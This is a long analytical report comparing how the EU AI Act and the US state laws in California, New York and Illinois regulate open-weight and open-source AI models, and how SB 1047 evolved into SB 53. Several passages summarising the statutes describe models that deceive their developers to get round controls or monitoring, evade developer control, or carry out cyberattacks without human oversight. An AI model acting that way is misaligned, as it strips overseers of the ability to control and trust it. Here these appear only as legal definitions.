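Before the Commission wrote its guidelines, the Open Source Initiative argued in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the Llama 3 licences fail the long-standing definition of open source software. It said the licences discriminate between users and restrict the fields in which people can use the models. By that definition, even the safety restrictions that the Commission tolerates could disqualify a licence.

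The Initiative's separate definition of open-source AI also covers more than the licence. It was published on 28 October 2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*. The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists* reported that the draft would require developers to provide sufficient information about their training data, as well as the source code and weights. An Apache-licensed model whose developer does not disclose information about its training data can therefore qualify for the EU's relief without meeting the Initiative's definition.

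In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to rule that models with restrictions like Llama's aren't open source under the Act. They included Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the law. Their letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), which the Open Source Initiative hosts, accuses Meta of prohibiting the use of Llama to train other AI systems and of forcing anyone who builds a highly successful product on it to negotiate a special licence.

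The Llama 4 licence, which had come out five days earlier, doesn't quite fit either accusation. It allows developers to train other models if they follow the naming rule. It also counts a company's users only at the time of Llama 4's release, so a start-up that passed 700 million users later wouldn't need a new licence. The members were still right that the licence isn't open source in the Act's sense, at least on the reading the Commission adopted three months later.

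They also complained that companies were withholding code and information about training data, which makes it hard for smaller firms to check the models they build on for bias, copyright and data protection problems. The Commission didn't give them what they wanted on this point. Their complaint has some merit, because the exemption for open models covers the duty to document the training process, and the weights don't reveal how the developer trained the model. The mandatory summary of training content provides only part of that information.

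Baker (2026), in *Europe and Open Source AI*, reports the objection that copyright and privacy make it impractical to require developers to release all their data, and that very few models, if any, would qualify under such a rule. The Initiative's requirement for information about the data is a compromise, and it has critics on both sides. Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project, writes that many people think the definition doesn't go far enough, while Peter Zaitsev, founder of the software company Percona, called it a "one size fits all" approach in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*. OpenForum Europe welcomed the definition in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* but expected more work on some parts.

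Some organisations prefer to grade openness. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three tiers. Baker suggests that the EU give more public funding and computing time to projects in the higher tiers, with the Initiative's definition as the minimum. Grading could work well for grants, but it is less useful for a legal exemption, because a model either qualifies or doesn't and somebody has to choose the cut-off.

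The guidelines haven't ended the uncertainty for developers. Hugging Face responded with a guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, in which it acknowledges that it can be difficult to know when the exemptions apply, and built an interactive tool to help. A year after the guidelines came out, Baker called for an official body, perhaps the AI Office, to issue guidance ensuring that anyone who claims the exemptions meets published criteria. This is meant to prevent "openwashing", in which companies present restricted models as open.

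The guidelines already contain criteria of this kind, but no list of approved licences. A developer whose licence has an unusual clause, like Kimi K2's, has to decide for itself whether the licence qualifies, and defend that decision if the AI Office disagrees.

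## What the EU Act excuses and what systemic-risk status brings back

A developer whose release meets the Act's open-source conditions doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators, or a separate set for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't need a representative there. If the model poses systemic risk, all three duties come back, along with safety duties that apply whatever the licence.

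| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Qualifying open-source model | Open-source systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No, under Article 53(2) | Yes |
| Information for downstream builders, Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No, under Article 53(2) | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
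| Authorised representative, for developers outside the EU, Article 54 | Yes | No, under Article 54(6) | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission of high-impact capabilities, Article 52(1) | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, Article 55(1)(a) | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks, Article 55(1)(b) | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) | No | No | Yes |

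Under the EU AI Act, developers of open-source models have fewer duties than developers of closed ones, unless the model has systemic-risk status, in which case the duties are the same. If an open-weight model's licence fails the Act's open-source test, as Llama 4's does, its developer has the same duties as the developer of a closed model.

### What the excused duties involve

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the file for regulators covers the model's architecture, how the developer trained and tested it, the data, and the computing resources and energy used. The developer must keep the file up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation for builders covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy and technical specifications, and what a company needs to integrate the model into a product. It must also describe the type and origin of the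 training data and how the developer selected it.

A qualifying open-source developer has already published the weights, architecture and instructions for use, which give builders much of what they need. These don't cover the results of the developer's own tests or the origin of the data, for which builders have only the public training-data summary. Article 53 doesn't require the developer of an exempt model to document its test results.

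Under Article 54, the AI Office can take up any compliance matter with the representative instead of the developer. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. A developer in Beijing or San Francisco with a qualifying model does not need a representative.

Every developer still needs a copyright policy, which must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. Exempt developers must also still cooperate with the European Commission, including its AI Office, and with national authorities under Article 53(3), because the exemption in the Commission's text of the article covers only the two documentation duties.

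### How a model loses the relief

The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, requires developers of such models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Some of these duties are much harder to carry out once the weights are public.

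A model can acquire systemic-risk status if its developer reports that its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, if the Commission discovers that it exceeded that threshold without being reported, or if the Commission designates it even though it is below the threshold.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, the notification should give the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer arrived at it.

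Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* justifies such early notice on the grounds that developers allocate computing resources well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. It singles out models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to implement after release. For an open-weight developer, the weeks between notification and publication may be the last time the AI Office can ask for changes that reach every user.

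**Rebuttal.** Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption, which the developer can contest by sending arguments with the notification. *Article 52* allows this "exceptionally", and the burden of proof is on the developer. The European Commission's guidelines ask for benchmark results, or forecasts if the model isn't finished, and advise adding details of the model's size, data and training methods. The Commission then considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, taking into account how far its compute exceeds the threshold.

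A developer can't use its safeguards as an argument against systemic-risk status, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risks, and the developer must keep assessing and reducing them. The duties continue while the developer contests the status, and end only when the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must show the developer a draft decision and give it a chance to respond.

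Suppose a developer trains an Apache-licensed model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model scores well below the leading models on benchmarks. The developer would have a reasonable case that the model should not be classified as a systemic-risk model. If the Commission agreed, the model would lose that classification and the open-source relief would apply again. The developer would have to notify the Commission again if the facts changed substantially, and the Commission could still designate the model later.

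A developer whose model was at the frontier when it notified the Commission is in a more awkward position. The model may be unremarkable two years later, but Article 52 provides for arguments against systemic-risk status only with the notification. Its procedure for later reassessment covers models the Commission designated, not those that qualified through compute. The Commission could solve this for every developer in that position at once by raising the compute threshold.

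If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold for systemic risk, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and may fine the developer. The systemic-risk duties then date back to when the model crossed the threshold, so the developer is already late in meeting them.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must judge, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The annex (in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) lists the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the model's reach in the EU market. A designated model's duties start when the Commission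 informs the developer. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

This power matters most for efficient open-weight models, such as those distilled from stronger ones, because their developers would keep their exemptions unless the Commission acted. If it acted after release, the developer would have to prepare the missing documentation, appoint a representative and start the Article 55 work for a model that other people were already running.

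One criterion fits open-weight models badly. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. People who download weights from a public repository don't register as business users with the developer, so a widely used open model could have few or none. The Commission would have to judge such a model by its download figures or capabilities. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reported six studies by the Commission's research arm, on subjects including compute thresholds and reach as a criterion for systemic risk.

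### Whether any open-weight model has lost it

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, subject to trade-secret protection. A search in early December 2026 found no official list and no decision designating an open-weight model, though either may exist. Notifications are even harder to trace, because developers send them to the Commission and the Act doesn't require anyone to announce them.

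The lack of public notices is weak evidence about whether open-weight models have crossed the systemic-risk threshold. Epoch AI estimates that four had done so by August 2025, and all four were available as weights or through a service before 2 August that year. The European Commission says developers of models that were on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Newer models have no such grace period, but they don't appear on any public list, so outsiders can only guess at their status.

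### Why lawmakers drew the line there

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI mainly by use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while lawmakers were still working on the text. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers of foundation models, then the term for large models with many applications. Parliament's version exempted open-source AI components but expressly excluded foundation models from that exemption.

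In July 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future objected in a joint paper that rules written with commercial products in mind would heavily burden collaborative projects. They asked lawmakers to clarify that putting a component in a public repository didn't by itself make its developer subject to the Act. For foundation models, they asked for proportionate requirements that took account of open development, rather than a blanket exemption.

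France, Germany and Italy went further that November, in a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models in general. They argued that the risks came from how people applied AI, not from the technology itself, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a young company with an interest in the outcome, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Mistral had published its first model's weights under an Apache licence two months earlier.

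In December 2023, negotiators reached a deal that rejected self-regulation but kept a code of practice. The duties are set in law and enforceable by fines, and following the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. Open-source developers are treated differently from commercial ones only in the requirements for documentation and an authorised representative, and only for models without systemic-risk status. It is hard to tell from the final text how much either paper contributed to that result.

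The Act's recitals explain the relief for open-source models. Recital 102 states that these models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and that a model is already highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. That is why the relief covers transparency duties. Recital 103 limits the relief to models that developers don't monetise. Recital 104 allows exceptions to transparency duties but states that openness is not enough to excuse the developer of a systemic-risk model from the rest of the Act.

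This reasoning is sound for the safety duties, including testing. Publishing a model's architecture doesn't make the model less capable of helping someone carry out a cyberattack, and once the weights are public, the developer can't recall the model or stop that person from using it.

The case is weaker for some of the duties the Act lifts. Publishing weights lets outsiders run their own tests, but it doesn't show them the results of the developer's tests. Transparency also has little to do with the duty to appoint a representative, who serves as the AI Office's contact inside the EU. The European Commission groups this duty with the two documentation duties and gives the same two reasons for exempting developers from all three. Recital 102's point about growth is a better reason for this exemption, since finding and paying a representative is a real burden for a small foreign project that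 earns nothing from its model.

### What the relief costs companies that build on open models

A company that builds exam-scoring software, which the Act treats as high-risk, will have to meet detailed requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight. If it builds on an ordinary closed model, Article 53(1)(b) entitles it to the information it needs from the model's developer. Eduverse, which covers education law, considers this the main reason the model rules matter to education companies. If the company builds on a qualifying open-source model instead, it gets the information that every such release must include, the training-data summary, and whatever else the developer chose to publish. The Act lets builders complain to the AI Office about a developer that breaks the rules, but an exempt developer doesn't break them by withholding its test results.

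Developers vary in what they choose to publish. Chae and colleagues collected the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. They searched each card for words linked to twelve kinds of risk, using a list based on a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also recorded whether each model had a licence and an acceptable-use policy.

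Of the 500 models, 498 had a card and 425 had an explicit licence, but only 376 had any fields specifically about safety and only 106 had an acceptable-use policy. The safety information in the cards was often just a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no description of what the developer had tested or how the model had failed.

The keyword counts overstate how well the cards cover risks. Chae and colleagues found words linked to information security in 288 cards, and words linked to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in 256. But both word lists include "capabilities", so a card that praises a model's coding capabilities would count as covering both topics. Probably well below half of the cards contain useful information about these dangers.

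Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how often model cards used governance-related terms. The developer's identity mattered much more, with Meta and Google using more safety-related terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. If builders' demand for information led developers to supply it, the most-downloaded models should have the fullest cards. The download result therefore counts against the idea that the market will supply the information the exemption lets developers omit, though a count of terms is a crude measure of how useful a card is.

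The study shows the standard of documentation that builders can expect when nobody requires it, but it can't measure the effect of the exemption. It doesn't compare exempt models with models whose developers have to provide documentation, and many developers in the sample would have had no such duty in January 2026 even without the exemption. Some of the models are too small to count as general-purpose, and those already on the EU market by August 2025 have until 2027 to comply.

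Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would list the other models that shaped a model's training, the methods its developer used to make it safe, and how the model behaved when people tried to misuse it. They designed the card to fit the documentation form in the EU's Code of Practice, so an exempt developer could fill it in voluntarily. They anticipate the objection that mandatory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform anyone, and reply that model cards are for technically capable readers. That reply is more convincing for companies with engineers to spare than for small ones.

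In return, builders can run the model on their own machines. This lets the exam-scoring company test it on real exam scripts without sending them to anyone, and keep using the same version for as long as it likes. A closed model's developer may supply better paperwork but later replace the model. So the exemption mostly moves work from the developer to the builder, and each company that builds on the model has to repeat it.

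### The separate exemption for open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the whole Act, subject to two limits that make the exemption very narrow. People sometimes cite it as though it covered open models.

Article 2(12) applies to systems, not models. Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A developer that uploads a general-purpose model's weights is releasing a model, so any exemption must come from Article 53(2). If Article 2(12) also covered models, Article 53(2) would have no purpose.

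The exemption also does not cover any system that is high-risk, that is prohibited under Article 5, or that has transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or marking generated images as artificial. An open-source tool for screening job applicants is high-risk, so its developer gets no relief. An open-source spam filter would qualify, but the Act imposes almost no obligations on spam filters anyway.

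### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act in dozens of places. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) calls later deadlines for high-risk systems the most significant change for most businesses, and doesn't list any change to the duties of model developers. The amendments, set out in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), rewrite only one provision in the chapter on general-purpose models, Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. They leave Articles 51 to 55, Article 2(12) and Annex XIII unchanged.

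Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to Article 5 has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose. It also covers any system that can foreseeably be made to produce such material without significant technical modification, if its provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) doesn't cover systems that fall under Article 5, so each new Article 5 prohibition narrows the exemption.

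A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists suitable precautions. Several, such as filtering requests and monitoring for abuse, work only while the provider runs the system. Others, such as cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse, happen before release, and an open-source provider would have to rely mainly on those. The recital makes some allowance for this. When users get round the safeguards, the provider's corrections need only be reasonable given how it released the system, and the recital gives open source as the example. Regulators and courts still have to decide whether a few hours of fine-tuning counts as a "significant technical modification".

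The other amendment, to Article 25(4), could restore some of what builders lose under Article 53(2). Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The amended paragraph lists AI models among the things suppliers provide, and the Omnibus adds fines for violations. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as exam scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

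From then on, the exam-scoring company could argue that the developer of its open-source model owes it an agreement, even though that developer owes it no documentation under Article 53. Neither the old wording nor the new explains how this would work when the company downloaded the model and the developer has never heard of it.

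## What SB 53 asks of a developer that publishes weights

California's law has no counterpart to the EU Act's open-source exemptions. In the text that AGORA reproduces, "open-weight" never appears, and "open-source" appears only once, in the list of groups the Department of Technology must hear from before it recommends changes to the definitions. The law also directs courts to interpret it liberally, in line with its purposes, which would make it harder for a developer to argue for an unwritten exemption.

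### Publishing weights as deployment

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model. Deploying means letting outsiders use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Anyone who downloads the weights can do all four. The word "copying" would add little if the definition covered only hosted models, because customers of a closed service can't normally copy the model.

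Giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it isn't deployment under SB 53, so a developer can send its weights to an outside testing firm before release without publishing anything. Calling a public download a research preview probably wouldn't earn it the same treatment, because most people who download a general-purpose model want to use it.

The wording works less well when a developer sells access first and publishes the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The report is due before or when the developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Selling access counts as deployment, so the report is due then. When the weights come out two weeks later, the model is neither new nor modified. On a plain reading, the developer owes no second report, even though it can't undo publishing the weights.

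### Who falls into which tier

A developer that has never begun training a frontier model has no duties under SB 53, however capable its models are. An earlier version of the bill also covered foundation models below the compute threshold. Legislators removed these models to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

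A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past the compute threshold, which may be months before it publishes anything. It remains one even if it later trains only smaller models, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit.

The $500 million threshold counts the developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, which are any companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner. SB 53 doesn't limit the total to revenue from AI or from California. A laboratory with no income of its own would therefore count as a large developer if it belonged to a retailer with more than $500 million in revenue. An independent laboratory that gave its weights away and sold little could stay below the threshold however many people used its model.

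| Duty or liability | No frontier model | Frontier developer, up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes |
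| Summaries of risk assessments in the transparency report | No | No | Yes |
| Publishing and following a safety framework | No | No | Yes |
| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | No | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | No | Yes |

### What every frontier developer owes

The basic transparency report has only seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its supported languages, its output types, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The developer can include them in an ordinary model card. For an open-weight model, the restrictions will mostly be those in the licence and any acceptable-use policy, so a developer using the MIT licence would have almost no restrictions to list.

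Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that all frontier developers must provide this report, not only those with over $500 million in revenue. SB 53 doesn't require the smaller ones to test the model for catastrophic risk or to disclose training compute, data or test results.

Small developers that discuss catastrophic risk must not make materially false or misleading statements about it or how they manage it. A small developer could comply by publishing nothing on the subject, but it would break the law if its model card falsely claimed that it had tested whether the model could help with biological weapons. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

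Frontier developers also can't silence or punish employees who report a serious danger or a breach of SB 53 to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may number only a few at a small laboratory. The developer must tell them about their rights.

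### What large developers owe on top

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, how it reduces the danger, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews all of this when deciding whether to deploy a model. That review matters most for open weights because the developer makes the deployment decision only once.

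The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says a developer must explain in its framework "whether and how" it assesses, mitigates and manages catastrophic risks. The law doesn't set a standard that the framework has to meet, so a framework could allow the developer to publish weights whatever its tests found.

Once a developer has a framework, SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. If the framework promises never to publish the weights of a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons, publishing them would violate SB 53, although nothing else in the statute forbids it. The developer could drop the promise first, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. It could therefore release the weights before explaining why it dropped the promise.

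The transparency report must also summarise the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments for the model, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps the developer took under the framework. The developer can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

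A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights still has this duty, because it may use the model internally long before anyone else can download it. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

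### Catastrophic risk and open release

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
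- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The human oversight condition excludes much possible misuse. A criminal who directed a downloaded model through each step of a cyberattack could cause billions of dollars in damage without meeting the definition, because a human was in charge. The condition does not apply to help with weapons. The definition treats misuse of closed models the same way.

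One of the two exclusions relevant to open weights covers harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This protects a developer when someone builds its downloaded model into a larger program that causes harm for reasons unrelated to the model. It doesn't protect the developer when the model caused much of the harm, and it applies equally to programs built on closed services.

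The other exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can use it to argue that its model merely repeats a textbook, but not that someone else's open-weight model already gives the same answers, which is a common defence of new open releases.

The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased" weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, but it doesn't have to cover the security of weights that have been published. A company planning to publish a model still has to guard the weights until then, since thieves could otherwise get them before the company has finished its tests. The EU Act's cybersecurity duty for systemic-risk models isn't limited to unreleased weights.

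### Incidents and deadlines

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines run from discovery, so a developer that never learns of an incident involving a downloaded copy doesn't miss either deadline.

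SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. Either can happen with a copy running on someone else's computer, and the statute doesn't require the developer to have been running the model.

SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" also includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or theft, if this causes death or injury. This would cover such a theft before release. After release, anyone may download the weights, and a permissive licence also allows modification, so neither would be unauthorised. It is less clear whether modifying the weights in breach of a restrictive licence would be "unauthorized".

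Finally, the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour that the developer deliberately provokes in a test doesn't count. A model could deceive its developer in this way during training, in internal use or on the developer's own paid service. A downloaded copy could hardly do so, because the developer neither controls nor monitors it.

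### Penalties stop at the large developers

Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies when "a large frontier developer" fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. No equivalent provision covers smaller frontier developers.

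A small company that releases a frontier model has legal duties but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 for ignoring most of them. The whistleblower rules are the exception, because an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation, ask the court to order it to stop, and recover legal fees if they win.

The Attorney General might also sue under California's general unfair-competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. SB 53 doesn't mention such suits, but it preserves duties and remedies under other laws.

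SB 53's lighter duties and lack of penalties for small companies matter for open weights because the harm a published model can do doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A small company may also have the least money for testing. The Legislature's findings include avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier as one of its aims. That explains the lighter duties, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out penalties when a small company's model is at the frontier.

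### Two companies with the same model

Suppose two companies without affiliates each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publish the weights under the MIT licence. One had $200 million in revenue last year, and the other had $2 billion.

Training each model used twice California's compute threshold, so both companies became frontier developers when training began. In the EU, each model's training compute would be twenty times the systemic-risk threshold, and the licence would normally not reduce the companies' obligations there either.

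By release day, the smaller company must post the seven basic items, which could fit in one paragraph of its model card. The larger company must post those items and summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also have a framework in place and have already sent the state its summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use.

On 1 June, each company learns that a copy of its model, running on a stranger's server with no human oversight, has carried out a cyberattack that caused $1.2 billion in property damage. Both must report the attack by 16 June. If a company found that the attack also put hospital patients in imminent danger, it would have to alert an authority within 24 hours. If the damage had been $400 million and nobody had been killed or hurt, probably neither company would have had to report the attack, because the threshold is $1 billion.

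If both companies ignore the deadline, both break the law, but section 22757.15 penalizes only the larger one, by up to $1 million. If the larger company had also failed to publish its framework and its transparency report, and a court treated each failure as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million, or 0.15% of its annual revenue. The statute has no rule for counting a violation that continues for months, so the Attorney General could argue for a larger penalty.

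The smaller company would count as large too if both companies had the same controlling owner, because their combined revenue would be $2.2 billion. It would also have been above the revenue threshold in an earlier version of the bill. According to the committee's analysis, amendments raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

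### New York and Illinois

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor Illinois's SB 315 contains a provision on open weights. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which sets out the amended RAISE Act, defines "deploy" in the same words as California's law. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition but also excludes making a model available mainly for research. That exclusion would slightly help a developer that shared its weights only with researchers, but a download open to everyone would still count as deployment. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and use California's compute and revenue thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized", and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common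 subjects.

New York's and Illinois's laws differ from California's in ways that affect open and closed developers alike, though some of the differences would work oddly for published weights. Both states give frontier developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. New York's penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. As in California, the penalties for missing reports, false statements and failing to follow a framework apply only to large developers. Illinois's engrossed bill, an earlier version of its law, has the same penalty amounts and the same restriction to large developers.

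New York's law covers only frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. This limit excludes few open-weight models, since one person running a copy in Manhattan might be enough to meet it. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they are doing academic research, which would cover a university that trained a frontier model and published the weights as part of that research. SB 53 has no such exemption. New York's new AI office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could require more information about open-weight releases without a new law.

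Illinois has the strictest requirements. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and keep an unredacted copy of each report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. A developer can end a closed model's deployment by switching it off, but it can't withdraw published weights, so it may have to keep audit reports for an open-weight model indefinitely.

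## How open-source objections changed California's law from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law, after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for what their models could do even after other people had altered them. Many opponents argued that no developer could accept that responsibility and still publish its weights. Neither bill exempted open-weight models, but Wiener cut back the duties opponents objected to, first by amending SB 1047 and then by writing SB 53 as a much lighter bill.

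### What SB 1047 first required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The original text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure SB 53 uses now, and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. A developer that matched that performance with less compute would therefore have had the same duties. This version had no cost or revenue threshold.

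Before training such a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that made certain harms significantly easier to cause, mainly mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes the model committed autonomously. A developer that could make the determination was exempt from most of the bill's requirements.

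The developer also had to account for changes after training, including fine-tuning by experts trying to bring out a dangerous ability. This applied to closed models too, but the developer of a closed model that failed the test could still release it behind filters and monitoring if those safeguards were enough to prevent the harm. A developer that published weights couldn't rely on such safeguards, because anyone who downloaded the model could remove them.

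A developer that couldn't make the determination had several duties before training began:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification;
- be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" of the model;
- write and follow a safety protocol, with tests that allowed for fine-tuning by outsiders;
- not start training if there was an unreasonable risk that someone could use the model, or a derivative of it, to cause one of the listed harms.

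Before release, the developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent people from using the model or a derivative to cause such harm. "Derivative" included modified and unmodified copies and combinations with other software. The definition excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model, so the original developer remained responsible no matter how much someone else retrained its model.

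The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. After actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could also order the developer to delete the model and its weights.

The bill defined an "open-source artificial intelligence model", but the definition didn't exempt anyone from the bill's requirements. The bill used the term only to define the duties of an advisory committee, which would write evaluation guidelines for some open-source developers and consider tax credits for others.

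### Shutting down copies that other people hold

The shutdown requirement caused the most alarm. The February text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person". It didn't specify which person. If it meant the developer, the developer had to be able to stop the model on its own computers, but if it meant anyone, a developer that published weights needed a way to stop every downloaded copy.

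Developers have no reliable way to shut down copies of a model that others have downloaded. These copies can run without an internet connection, and users can remove any code meant to disable them. The law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that it is "essentially impossible" for open-source developers to track changes and ensure that an off switch works.

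Wiener maintained that he had never meant to require this. But critics had some basis for reading the bill that way, because the Legislature's own staff had described the requirement broadly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, described a "kill switch" for all copies and derivatives on all computers and left out the words about custody and control.

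By early June, Wiener had limited the shutdown to machines held by the developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. The bill also excluded models that people had obtained under a licence granted without individual discretion or negotiation. This wording describes an open licence, but the California Chamber of Commerce complained that it was unnecessarily hard to interpret.

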